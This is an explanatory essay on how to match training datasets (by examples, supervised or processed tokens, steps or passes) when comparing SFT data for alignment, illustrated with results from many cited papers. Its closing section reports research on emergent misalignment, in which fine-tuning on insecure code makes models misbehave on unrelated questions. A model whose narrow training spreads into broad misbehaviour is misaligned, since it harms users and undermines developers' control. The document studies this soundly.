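# What to hold fixed when comparing datasets for alignment training

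## Why two datasets cannot be matched on everything

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to predict the responses in a set of example conversations. It comes after pretraining, the much longer stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers use SFT to shape how an assistant behaves, including whether it follows instructions, what it refuses, and whether it admits that it does not know something. This behavior depends heavily on the conversations, so researchers who want a well-behaved model often compare datasets by training a copy of the same model on each one and testing how the copies behave.

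Ideally the copies would differ only in the content of their data. But datasets also differ in the length of their conversations, which affects almost everything else a researcher might want to hold constant. A thousand short conversations contain less text than a thousand long ones. If the researcher removes conversations from the long set until both sets contain the same amount of text, the long set will have fewer conversations. Matching means making two training runs equal in a stated quantity, and the choice of quantity can determine which dataset performs better.

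### Tokens, loss and masking

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so even the length of a text in tokens depends on the model. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that examples in one business dataset averaged 167 response tokens with the Qwen3 tokenizer and 129 with the Llama tokenizer.

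At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. The number that training pushes down is the loss, which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual of a standard training library, defines for a sequence of *n* tokens as

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

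Here θ stands for the model's weights, y_t for the token at position *t*, and y_{<t} for all the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. In practice, trainers average the loss over many tokens, either per token or per conversation, and a later section covers that choice.

Trainers normally mask part of each conversation, which means leaving it out of the loss. The model still reads the user's messages and the system's instructions, because the response makes no sense without them, but it is not trained to produce them. The tokens included in the loss are the supervised tokens. The processed tokens are all the tokens the model reads in training, masked or not, and they determine most of the computation required. Masking the user's turns usually improves results modestly. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training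 Playbook*, an account of how the company built a small open model, reports gains of a few points, with the largest on a test of following explicit instructions.

The two token counts may be close for short chats, but they differ widely in agent transcripts, where the model acts over many turns, calling tools such as a command line and reading their output. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on such transcripts, computing the loss only on the model's own reasoning, replies and tool calls and masking the tool output. That output has to stay in the transcript because each action responds to it, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes keeping whole chains of actions and observations together as one training example for that reason. Long prompts also widen the gap, even without tools. In the business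 dataset that O'Neill and colleagues measured at 167 response tokens, the average input was 5,513 tokens, or about 33 for every supervised token.

The count of supervised tokens also depends on how the trainer handles conversations with several turns. According to a chapter summary from the technical publisher Manning, it is common either to train only on the assistant's last turn or to train on every assistant turn and mask the user's. Both methods give the same count for a single question and answer, but for a transcript with fifty actions the counts can differ by a factor of about fifty, even though the files are identical.

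### Batches, steps, passes and packing

A trainer updates the model once per batch of conversations. It computes the gradient, which is the direction to move the weights to lower the loss on that batch, and then moves them. This update is called a gradient step. A full run through the dataset is a pass, or epoch. Hugging Face's library logs steps, epochs and processed tokens separately, and the three counts advance at different rates for different data.

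When every batch holds the same number of examples, the step count is the number of examples presented to the model divided by the batch size, regardless of how long the examples are. The runs in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) used eight processors, each of which worked through 16 examples before every update, for a batch size of 128. The mathematics runs presented 97,024 examples and took 758 steps, while the programming runs presented 96,000 and took 750.

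Conversations in a batch have unequal lengths, and without packing the trainer fills up the short ones with padding, blank tokens that use computation but contribute nothing to training. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Packing Analysis*, describe packing as combining different training sequences to fill the model's maximum input length, a technique adopted from pretraining for SFT. A packed batch has a roughly fixed number of tokens but a varying number of conversations. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports packing conversations into sequences of 131,072 tokens, with 256 sequences per batch. The *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) gives its batch size as 32 million tokens.

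A packed batch holds far more text than an unpacked one of the same nominal size, so a pass over the data takes fewer steps. Hugging Face found that packing put up to 33 times as many real tokens into each step and made training three to five times faster. But at a nominal batch size of 128, the packed model did markedly worse on some tests than the unpacked one, and average scores fell once the batch size exceeded 32. Both models had made a single pass over the same data, so the difference came from how the trainer grouped it. The packed model took fewer, larger steps, and the experiment cannot show which of these changes did the damage, because on a fixed dataset larger steps also mean fewer steps.

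### What a data ablation is for

An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a training recipe to find out what it contributes. Hugging Face states the usual rule: "Change only one variable per ablation, while keeping everything else constant." If two things change and the model improves, nobody can tell which change was responsible. In a data ablation, the architecture stays fixed and the training data varies. Alignment researchers usually measure some behaviour, such as how often the model deceives a user or oversteps its instructions.

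The training loss is a poor substitute for that outcome. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, but the *Playbook* points out that this does not make the model more capable. Similarly, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* warns against comparing loss levels across its own training stages, because each stage changed the sources, the packing and the share of assistant tokens.

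The one-variable rule is easy to apply to a learning rate, which is a single number, but swapping one dataset for another changes several things at once. It changes the topics, style and quality of the responses, which the researcher wants to study. It also changes the number of conversations, their length and how much of each one enters the loss. Matching is meant to remove these differences in quantity.

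### The accounting

Let a dataset have *N* conversations with a mean of *L* supervised tokens and *P* processed tokens each. One pass then covers

- T = N × L supervised tokens, and
- M = N × P processed tokens.

Over *E* passes both totals grow by a factor of *E*. If each batch holds *B* conversations, the number of gradient steps is

S = E × N / B

and length does not appear in it. If the trainer packs conversations into batches of *K* processed tokens, the number of steps is

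S = E × N × P / K

and length does appear, through *P*. (Real packing leaves small gaps, so the true figure is slightly higher.) *L* and *P* have to be the values that remain after masking and after any cut at a maximum length. The cut can be severe. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) used a limit of 2,048 tokens, which covered most of its responses; the same limit would remove about 95% of a 40,000-token transcript.

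Two datasets with different values of *L* cannot match on both *N* and *N × L*. The same holds for *P*. The ratio of *P* to *L* also usually differs between datasets, so matching them on supervised tokens usually leaves them with different numbers of processed tokens.

O'Neill and colleagues took 5,000 examples from each of four business datasets and trained for one pass, so runs with the same batch size also had the same number of steps. The number of supervised tokens still differed widely between the datasets.

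| Dataset | Examples | Input tokens per example | Supervised tokens per example | Supervised tokens in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5,000 | 5,513 | 167 | 0.83 million |
| Leasing | 5,000 | 8,974 | 219 | 1.10 million |
| Security | 5,000 | 12,959 | 998 | 4.99 million |
| Docs | 5,000 | 20,084 | 3,019 | 15.09 million |

These counts use the Qwen3 tokenizer. From the top row to the bottom, supervised tokens per example rise 18-fold (23-fold with the Llama tokenizer), while input tokens rise less than fourfold. Within each model family, the number of supervised tokens accounted for about 60% of the variation in final loss, and the loss before training accounted for 2% or less. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that raw losses are not comparable across datasets. With only four datasets, though, the effect of the number of supervised tokens can't be separated from the effects of other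 differences between the datasets, so the 60% may partly reflect subject matter.

### Two datasets, worked through

This example, which later sections also use, compares two invented datasets. Dataset A has 10,000 conversations in which an assistant gives careful advice, each with 600 supervised and 1,000 processed tokens. Dataset B has 1,000 agent transcripts in which a model completes tasks without exceeding its permissions, each with 6,000 supervised and 40,000 processed tokens. A researcher wants to know which dataset improves a model's conduct more. The table gives the totals under four kinds of matching, with 64 conversations per batch and steps rounded to the nearest whole number.

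| Matched on | Dataset | Conversations | Supervised tokens | Processed tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tokens (one full pass each) | A | 10,000 | 6 million | 10 million | 156 |
| | B | 1,000 | 6 million | 40 million | 16 |
| Examples | A | 1,000 | 0.6 million | 1 million | 16 |
| | B | 1,000 | 6 million | 40 million | 16 |
| Processed tokens | A | 10,000 | 6 million | 10 million | 156 |
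| | B | 250 | 1.5 million | 10 million | 4 |
| Steps (by repeating B) | A | 10,000 | 6 million | 10 million | 156 |
| | B | 1,000, ten times each | 60 million | 400 million | 156 |

The numbers are chosen so that one pass over each dataset gives equal supervised tokens, but the model trained on A gets ten times as many updates and the model trained on B processes four times as much text. Matching on examples also matches the number of updates, because batch size is counted in conversations, but it gives the model trained on A only a tenth as many supervised tokens as the model trained on B. Matching on processed tokens gives the model trained on B only four updates, which is hardly enough to judge a dataset.

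Packing would reverse which dataset gets more steps. If every batch held 64,000 processed tokens, which is what 64 conversations from A contain, one pass over A would still take 156 steps, but one pass over B would take 625. One pass over each dataset therefore gives A ten times as many updates as B without packing and a quarter as many with it. With the 32-million-token batches of the Motif report, all of A would fill less than a third of one batch.

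A researcher can match one more column, but each way of doing so changes something else. Shrinking the batch for B to about six transcripts makes one pass take roughly 156 steps, so supervised tokens, passes and steps all match A. But each update then draws on about six situations for B and 64 for A, and batch size also affects training. O'Neill and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of tokens, a smaller batch takes more steps and reaches a lower loss. Repeating B ten times gives it enough steps at the original batch size, but a repeated transcript may be worth less than a new one. As a last resort, the researcher could cut the transcripts in B to the length of the conversations in A. This matches everything but tests a different dataset, since the length of an agent's task may be what makes the transcript useful.

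### What each match measures

Suppose that one transcript from B improves the model's conduct as much as *r* conversations from A, and that these improvements add up. (In a real run they will not add up exactly, because returns diminish.) B then improves conduct more than A when *r* exceeds a break-even value, which depends on what the two datasets are matched on.

| Matched on | Question | B wins if one transcript is worth more than |
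|---|---|---|
| Examples | How much does each item that someone wrote or collected contribute? | 1 conversation from A |
| Supervised tokens | How much does each token of demonstrated behaviour contribute? | 10 conversations |
| Processed tokens | How much does each token of computation contribute? | 40 conversations |
| Steps, 64 conversations per batch | How much does each update contribute? | 1 conversation |
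| Steps, packed batches | How much does each update contribute? | 40 conversations |
| Share of a mixture | What does the dataset add in a fixed place within a larger training set? | 1, 10 or 40, depending on how the share is counted |

For any *r* between 1 and 40, the ranking of the two datasets flips somewhere in the table. Two researchers could both run careful experiments on the same files and disagree about which dataset is better, because the answer depends on which quantity they hold fixed.

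The value of each item matters most when items are scarce, for example when experts write each conversation by hand. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) compared ten datasets by drawing either 1,000 or 20,000 examples from each, without matching token counts, and trained more than 1,000 models. The mean length of a dataset's examples correlated only modestly with the results, so a difference in tokens does not always determine the outcome. However, these were ordinary instruction, mathematics and programming datasets, and agent transcripts can be much longer.

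Li and colleagues compared six datasets of agent transcripts and trained every run on exactly 36,363,275 supervised tokens, reasoning that equal numbers of transcripts would have given very unequal amounts of training signal. To reach that total, one run went through 3,071 transcripts and another through 15,613. A dataset of only 1,112 transcripts needed more than six passes. They also tied the learning-rate schedule to supervised tokens, so that it ended at the same point for every dataset. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the total text processed and the computation used remained unequal.

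Processed tokens are the natural unit when computing time is the limit, though only an approximate one, because a token in a very long sequence takes more computation than a token in a short one. Jha, Leplat and Phan (2025) note in *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* that a 10-token arithmetic question and a 500-token reasoning problem each count as one example but take very different amounts of computation. Their method for choosing training data divides an example's estimated value by its length raised to a power γ. It ranks examples by value per item when γ = 0 and by value per token when γ = 1. They recommend γ = 1.6, which penalises length more heavily than either.

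Matching on steps keeps the number of updates equal. This matters most in studies that vary the amount of data, because more data normally means more steps. *Model-Aware Data Selection* trains for one pass at every dataset size and warns that its curves therefore mix "more data" with "more updates". It calls its comparisons at a fixed size exact because every selection method gets the same number of steps. Those comparisons do match examples and steps, but a method that selects longer responses still trains on more tokens.

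Developers often have to decide what share a new dataset should get in a mixture, which is a training set made of several datasets in stated proportions. If a developer adds 1,000 conversations from A or B to 9,000 general conversations of the same length as those in A, the additions make up 10% of the conversations either way. But they supply 10% of the supervised tokens if they come from A and 53% if they come from B.

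A researcher can run more than one comparison, each matching the datasets on a different quantity. *DataEvolver* (2026), which presents an automatic method for preparing training data, equalised the number of examples in its main experiments. Because preparation can change the length of an example, it added a control with 1.5 million tokens on each side. Training on the prepared data still gave higher scores, 98.4% against 86.5% on the easier half of a science test and 92.2% against 89.0% on the harder half, so the advantage in that control did not come from having more tokens.

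## Matching on examples, conversations or tokens

The simplest way to match two datasets is to take the same number of examples from each. In studies of data selection, the automatic choice of a small training set from a large pool, researchers usually fix a number of examples, such as 10,000, have each method select that many, and train one model on each resulting set. An equal count is easy to check, and it suits a developer who pays about the same for every example. But the dataset with longer responses then trains the model on more text. If that dataset does better, the reason may be what its examples contain or how much text they hold, a problem called the length confound.

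### How much length varies at equal counts

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, compared ten ways of choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 93,000 long, step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The resulting subsets ranged from 34.9 million to 142.3 million tokens, and those with more tokens tended to have higher average scores on eight mathematics tests (rank correlation 0.85). The extra tokens may have raised the scores, but harder problems need longer solutions and may also teach more. A comparison at equal numbers of examples cannot separate these explanations. The best subset, which Lee and colleagues chose with their own method, scored 60.73 with 86.9 million tokens, while the largest scored 58.73.

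Selection methods often have an unintended bias towards long or short examples. Many score each token and combine the results into one score per example. An average over 20 tokens varies more than an average over 2,000, so short examples are overrepresented at both the top and bottom of the ranking. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) describes this bias in its own scores and addresses it by sorting the pool into ten bins by length and taking the same number of top-scoring examples from each.

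Methods that score examples by their gradients can have a similar bias, which a later section explains. In *TRIM* (2025), two such methods picked examples with mean lengths of 259 and 323 tokens for a mathematics test, while the paper's own method picked examples averaging 446. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), mean response lengths range from 115 to 317 tokens across several subsets of 10,000 examples. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares LESS, which matches gradients, with two methods that match a model's internal representations of the text, one of them RDS+. LESS picked shorter examples for every target task, and the paper suggests that longer examples may explain why the other two methods did well.

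### What counts as one example

Whether two datasets have the same number of examples also depends on what the researcher counts as an example. It may be a whole conversation, a single turn, or a packed sequence that joins many conversations. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with 100 tokens from the user and 200 from the assistant. A trainer can handle it in several ways.

| Treatment of the conversation | Examples | Supervised tokens | Processed tokens |
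|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, with every reply in the loss | 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Whole, with only the last reply in the loss | 1 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Split by turn, with the earlier turns as context and only the newest reply in the loss | 10 | 2,000 | 16,500 |
| Split by turn, with the earlier turns as context and every reply in the loss | 10 | 11,000 | 16,500 |
| Split by turn, without the earlier turns | 10 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

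Splitting a conversation with ten replies into one example per reply produces ten examples. If each example repeats the conversation so far, the model processes 5.5 times as much text. If the loss also covers the earlier replies, the model trains on the first reply ten times and on the last reply once. Dropping the earlier turns keeps the token counts down, but the model then trains on replies without the messages that led to them.

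The choice of unit can decide the result of a comparison even when the counts are equal. For example, one dataset might have 1,000 ten-turn conversations and the other 1,000 single questions with answers. The two match when each conversation counts as one example. If the conversations are split by turn, the first dataset has 10,000 examples. Cutting it back to 1,000 discards nine tenths of its replies, but keeping all 10,000 means that a pass at 64 examples per batch takes about 156 steps instead of 16. The ten examples from each conversation are also not independent, because they share one user and one problem.

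A count of packed sequences is effectively a count of tokens. In the previous section's example, a sequence of 131,072 tokens holds 131 conversations from dataset A but three transcripts from dataset B. If each packed sequence counts as an example, "one thousand examples" could mean 131,000 conversations or 3,000 transcripts, so a paper that reports such a number needs to name the unit.

### Testing whether length explains a gain

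The choice of control matters because datasets with the same number of examples can contain different numbers of tokens. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, wanted models to carry out several linked tasks in one request, such as translating a question and then answering it. They started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to extend many of the instructions by splitting a task in two or adding a task before or after it. The same model wrote the answers for both the original and the sequential version. The number of examples stayed at 52,000, but the mean answer grew from about 296 tokens to about 426.

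Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each version, and the model trained on the sequential version scored higher on all eight tests. Because that version also contained 44% more answer text, they added two controls. For the first, they sampled sequential examples until they had as many output tokens as the original set, which took 36,000 examples. For the second, they paired 40,000 original examples with 40,000 sequential examples of the same length.

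| Test | Original, 52K | Sequential, 52K | Sequential, 36K (output tokens equal to the original 52K) | Original, 40K (paired by length) | Sequential, 40K (paired by length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.3 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| ARC (science questions) | 49.7 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 52.7 | 51.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 17.7 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.9 | 57.4 | 54.3 |
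| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open questions) | 7.9 | 15.0 | 16.6 | 14.7 | 11.7 |
| XQuAD (multilingual reading) | 38.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 27.4 | 40.0 |
| MGSM8K (multilingual mathematics) | 15.7 | 32.9 | 28.0 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| SeqEval (chained instructions) | 46.3 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 40.9 | 45.7 |

With equal output tokens, training on the sequential data still gave higher scores on all eight tests, so the total amount of text does not explain its gain. With examples of equal length, it lowered scores on the five general tests by 0.9 to 3.3 points, but raised them by 4.8 to 12.6 points on the three tests that ask for several steps, which is the skill Hu and colleagues set out to teach.

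On GSM8K, the original data scored 17.7 with all 52,000 examples and 31.4 with the 40,000 paired ones, presumably because pairing by length kept the longer original answers and dropped many short ones. Much of the sequential data's advantage in school mathematics therefore seems to come from longer answers. However, the second control fits several tasks into the length of one, so it may remove some of what makes the data sequential as well as the extra length.

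Hu and colleagues also split the sequential examples back into single tasks, so that the same content made 98,000 examples instead of 52,000. Scores fell on all eight tests, including from 34.5 to 23.7 on GSM8K and from 50.3 to 11.9 on SeqEval. Arranging the tasks as a dialogue, with a reply after each instruction, brought the SeqEval score back up to 30.5. Training on nearly twice as many examples with the same content gave a worse model, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a dataset.

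### Choosing the longest responses

If longer answers help by themselves, a selection method could choose examples by length alone. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared the result with models trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo graded highest (a method called AlpaGasus), and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had selected or written by hand.

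GPT-4 judged pairs of replies and preferred the model trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses to all three rival models. That model won 46.3% of comparisons against LIMA, the strongest rival, and lost 28.3%. Yet GPT-3.5-Turbo had graded most of those 1,000 examples 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 that AlpaGasus normally requires.

The total amount of text cannot explain this result, because the full Alpaca set contains the 1,000 longest examples plus 51,000 others, and LIMA's examples are more than twice as long as the Alpaca examples that outperformed them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses carry more information and are harder to memorise, but their results include exceptions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4-Turbo, the 1,000 longest examples from a second dataset, Evol-Instruct, reached a win rate of 4.09%, against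 4.32% for the 1,000 with the highest grades. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the longest Alpaca examples reached 4.80%, behind both AlpaGasus (4.87%) and LIMA (5.64%).

Lee and colleagues tested the same rule in 2026 on much longer data. Training on the 10,000 longest mathematics solutions gave a score of 58.73, against 55.03 for a random 10,000, and only one of the other methods did better with that number of examples. But the longest solutions held 2.4 times as many tokens as the random ones, and RDS+ came within about half a point of their score with 40% fewer tokens. The rule helped less in science, where the 5,000 longest solutions had nearly three times the tokens of a random 5,000 and gained 1.4 points on one test and 1.1 on another. Picking the longest responses is still a strong baseline when examples are scarce, but its extra tokens are a drawback if computation is the main limit.

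### Long replies and AI judges

Response length can also bias the evaluation. Models trained on long responses write long replies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model that Zhao and colleagues trained on the longest Alpaca responses wrote replies about three times as long as those of the model trained on the whole set. AI judges may prefer longer replies regardless of quality. If they do, a dataset can win because of that bias. Matching tokens in training does not prevent this, because a model trained on 1,000 long responses will still tend to write longer replies than a model trained on 10,000 short ones.

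There is some evidence that judged tests are more sensitive to conversation length than other tests. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 conversations from a pool of 939,000 and varied how strongly the selection favoured long ones. Scores from an AI judge changed more than scores on tests with checkable answers, which stayed fairly stable.

Longer replies can also be worse. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, describe models that begin with a correct answer and then invent facts. They suspect that the models imitate the long, detailed style of their training data without having learned enough facts to support it. Models they trained on simplified versions of the same responses invented facts less often. A researcher who measures honesty might therefore rate a dataset poorly because its responses are long,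 even if their content teaches honesty well.

Zhao and colleagues ran several checks for judge bias:

- They prevented the rival models from ending a reply before 150 tokens, which brought the replies to similar lengths. The judges still preferred the longest-response model, although a forced continuation may only add padding.
- With Mistral-7B models, they asked for more paragraphs or fewer words in the prompt. The longest-response model still won when its replies averaged 184 tokens against 197 for one rival and 158 against 143 for another.
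- They let their best model write longer replies. Average length rose by 38%, and the win rate slipped from 7.88% to 7.83%.
- They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the 1,000 longest training responses. The new model's replies were slightly shorter than before, yet its win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00%.
- They collected 425 human judgements against the full Alpaca model and told the raters to disregard length. The longest-response model won 71.0% of them.

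None of these checks is decisive alone, and the raters may not have been able to ignore length when asked to. But together, the checks make it unlikely that judge bias explains the whole effect.

Length-controlled evaluation corrects the score for reply length. AlpacaEval 2.0 publishes both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one. For the second, a statistical model estimates how the judge's choice depends on the two competing models, the instruction, and the difference in length between the replies. The statistical model then predicts how often each competing model would win if the replies were the same length.

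This correction can reverse a result. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the WizardLM dataset and on subsets with 10% of its examples. They chose one subset with their own method and another with IFD, an older method that favors examples whose instruction gives the model little help in predicting the response.

| Training data | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
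|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 6.02 | 14.75 |
| 10%, chosen by IFD | 6.34 | 12.82 |
| 10%, chosen by the new method | 6.11 | 13.13 |

Both subsets did better than the whole dataset on the raw rate but worse on the controlled rate. But when Han and Huang used another dataset, Alpaca-GPT4, with the same model, both subsets did better on both rates.

Length control adjusts only the test, so it cannot undo the effect of training on more text. It can also overcorrect. If a reply is longer because it covers a risk the other reply omits, the adjustment may remove credit the reply deserved. Tests with a checkable outcome, such as whether an agent exceeded its permissions, don't need a judge.

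### Equal numbers of tokens

Matching on tokens removes the difference in total text, but the researcher has to choose whether to count all the tokens the model processes or only the supervised ones, which enter the loss. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, set separate budgets for the prompt tokens kept as context and the response tokens that enter the loss. Deleting a prompt token shortens the sequence, but taking a response token out of the loss does not, because the model still processes the whole response.

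For example, a conversation from dataset A has 400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens. Halving both budgets cuts the supervised tokens from 600 to 300 but the processed tokens only from 1,000 to 800. Two studies could both claim to train on "half the tokens" and mean different things.

Tokenizers differ, so examples matched on token count for one model may not match for another. Hu and colleagues paired their examples by length under the Llama 3 tokenizer, so the pairs would not match exactly for a Mistral model. A researcher who trains models from several families has to recount tokens with each tokenizer and may end up with slightly different subsets.

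Even an exact token total hides how the text is divided. Ten thousand responses of 100 tokens and 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens both come to a million. Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that this division matters, and they propose the formula

$$\text{Accuracy} = A\,V^{b} M^{c} + E, \qquad V = N \times L$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *L* their average length in tokens, and *M* the size of the model. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to their results. They report that the composition of the data had a significant effect in their experiments. But *N × L* is the total number of tokens, so the formula predicts the same accuracy for both million-token datasets. To express the effect, it would need separate exponents for *N* and *L*.

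### Selecting data under a token budget

A token budget changes which examples are worth choosing. The selection rule of Jha and colleagues gives example *i* the score

$$\rho_i = \frac{p_i}{\ell_i^{\,\gamma}}$$

where *p_i* is the example's estimated value, which they call its price, and *ℓ_i* is its length in tokens, including the instruction. The price combines several signals, such as how uncertain the model is about the response and how unusual the example is. The method works down the ranking and adds every example that still fits, until it has used up the budget.

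The exponent γ sets how much more valuable a long example must be to rank equally with a short one. An example *k* times as long needs *k*^γ times the value. If a transcript from dataset B has 40 times as many processed tokens as a conversation from dataset A, it needs the same value at γ = 0, 40 times the value at γ = 1, and about 366 times the value at the recommended setting of 1.6. The recommended setting would probably exclude almost every agent transcript.

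A standard argument for γ = 1 is that if the values of examples add up, and each example is small compared with the budget, then taking the highest value per token first nearly maximizes the total value within the budget. A larger exponent needs another reason, for instance that the value estimates are too high for long examples. Jha and colleagues give an empirical reason from their trials, where exponents below 1 led to too many long examples and poor coverage of the subject, exponents above 2 risked missing complex reasoning, and results were similar between 1.4 and 1.8.

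The mathematics experiment is too weak to settle the question. Its 60,000 tokens covered between 117 and 302 problems, depending on the method, and each resulting model solved only about 2% of the test problems. The differences between methods were no larger than the typical spread between runs.

The same experiment shows that selecting datasets with equal token budgets does not guarantee equal amounts of training. Both sets contain 60,000 tokens, but one has 117 problems and the other has 302 shorter ones. Training ran for 100 steps of eight examples each, or 800 examples counting repeats, so one model went through its 117 problems almost seven times while the other went through its 302 problems fewer than three times. The model trained on the 117 longer problems therefore processed about 2.6 times as much text.

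### Long examples with one important decision

Token matching can seem unfair to agent data. Suppose a transcript from dataset B has 6,000 supervised tokens, most of them routine commands. At one point the model finds a password it has no permission to use and asks the user what to do, which takes 50 tokens. Those 50 tokens may be the reason for including the transcript, but token matching counts all 6,000. In the same number of tokens, dataset A supplies ten conversations, each with a piece of careful advice.

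One reply is that the routine tokens should count, because they enter the loss and make up nearly all of what the model learns to produce. If only the decision matters, the researcher can mask everything else. Wu and colleagues train this way. The model processes the complete response, but only selected tokens enter the loss. The transcript would then count as 50 supervised tokens. It would still count as 40,000 processed tokens, which accurately reflects the computation it takes, because the model has to process everything that led up to the decision.

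Masking requires the researcher to know which tokens matter. Wu and colleagues estimate this from gradients on a validation set, but they tested the method on mathematics, programming and instruction following, where the tokens that matter may be easier to find than in an agent transcript. Training on the routine steps may also help, because a model that trains only on the moments when an agent stops and asks could learn to stop too often. Matching on the number of decisions and reporting the token counts beside the result is a simpler way to measure how much each recorded decision helps. The choice of unit also matters for shorter conversations, including those in Anthropic's advice dataset, which a later section covers.

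### Comparing datasets under both budgets

Researchers can also run the comparison twice, once with the same number of examples and once with the same number of tokens. Cui and colleagues did this to compare their selection method, H-MSAE, with an earlier one, MIG. They used the model Qwen3-4B and averaged three training runs in each condition.

| Matched on | H-MSAE | MIG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
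| 50,000 examples | 58.86 | 57.30 | 1.56 |
| 123.73 million supervised tokens | 58.86 | 57.79 | 1.07 |

MIG gained about half a point under the token budget, so roughly a third of the original difference seems to come from the amount of text. This estimate is rough because MIG's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points across runs. Cui and colleagues also warn that runs matched on tokens could still differ in the number of steps and in how the learning rate changed during training.

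In another control they fixed the mix of lengths instead of the total. They divided the pool into 40 bins by length and gave every method the same quota from each bin. H-MSAE scored 58.86, selection by a quality score alone scored 58.14, and random selection scored 56.64. Like the pairing by length in the sequential-instructions experiment, this control tests whether a method chooses well among examples of similar length. It is less strict than the pairing because lengths can still vary within a bin and token totals can differ between methods.

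Running both comparisons is not always necessary. Matching on examples favours the dataset with longer responses, because it supplies more text, while matching on tokens favours the dataset with shorter responses, because it supplies more examples. A dataset that wins the comparison favouring the other should therefore win both. For example, if the dataset with longer responses wins at equal tokens, it should also win at equal examples, where it has even more text.

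This shortcut works only if more data of the same kind does no harm, which is not always true. A model trained on 36,000 examples of Hu and colleagues' sequential data scored higher than one trained on 52,000 on five of the eight tests, although two of those differences were only 0.1 points.

The dataset with longer examples can do better when the number of examples is equal but worse when the number of tokens is equal. Which dataset is better then depends on whether examples or tokens are scarcer. The greater the difference in length, the more room there is for this reversal, as the break-even values for datasets A and B showed. In the sequential-instructions experiment, the longer answers had only 1.4 times as many tokens as the shorter ones, and the same dataset did better on both comparisons.

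## Matching on gradient steps and passes over the data

At 64 conversations per batch, one pass over dataset A takes 156 steps and one pass over dataset B takes 16. If the model trained on A behaves better, this may be because A's advice is more useful than B's transcripts, or because the model trained on B changed too little to show an effect.

### Why the number of updates matters

Researchers usually fine-tune with Adam or a close variant. Adam is an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, give its update as

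$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, m_t is a running average of recent gradients, v_t is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. Because the rule divides the average gradient by its typical size, multiplying the loss by ten would leave the update almost unchanged. A weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step, whatever the data. At equal learning rates, 156 steps therefore allow about ten times as much movement as 16. The data determines the direction of each update, and whether successive updates add up or cancel out.

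Some researchers match this total movement directly. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tests a way to stop fine-tuning from making a model misbehave, set up a long run so that its first pass would resemble an earlier one-pass run. The earlier run's learning rate fell linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, so the long run used a constant rate of half that starting value. *Propensities Please* (2026), which trains models on synthetic documents to implant particular facts, reports that the exact settings mattered little as long as the tokens per fact and the total movement of the weights stayed constant.

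### How behaviour changes during a run

Research on emergent misalignment shows how much the number of steps can matter. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models for one pass over 5,400 programming examples (about 40 steps) and tested copies saved during training.

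After 8 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill, but its alignment scores did not differ significantly from those of a copy trained on secure code. By the end of the pass, it was clearly misaligned. Eight steps at 128 examples per batch use 1,024 examples, so a researcher who trained for one pass on only those examples might have called the dataset harmless.

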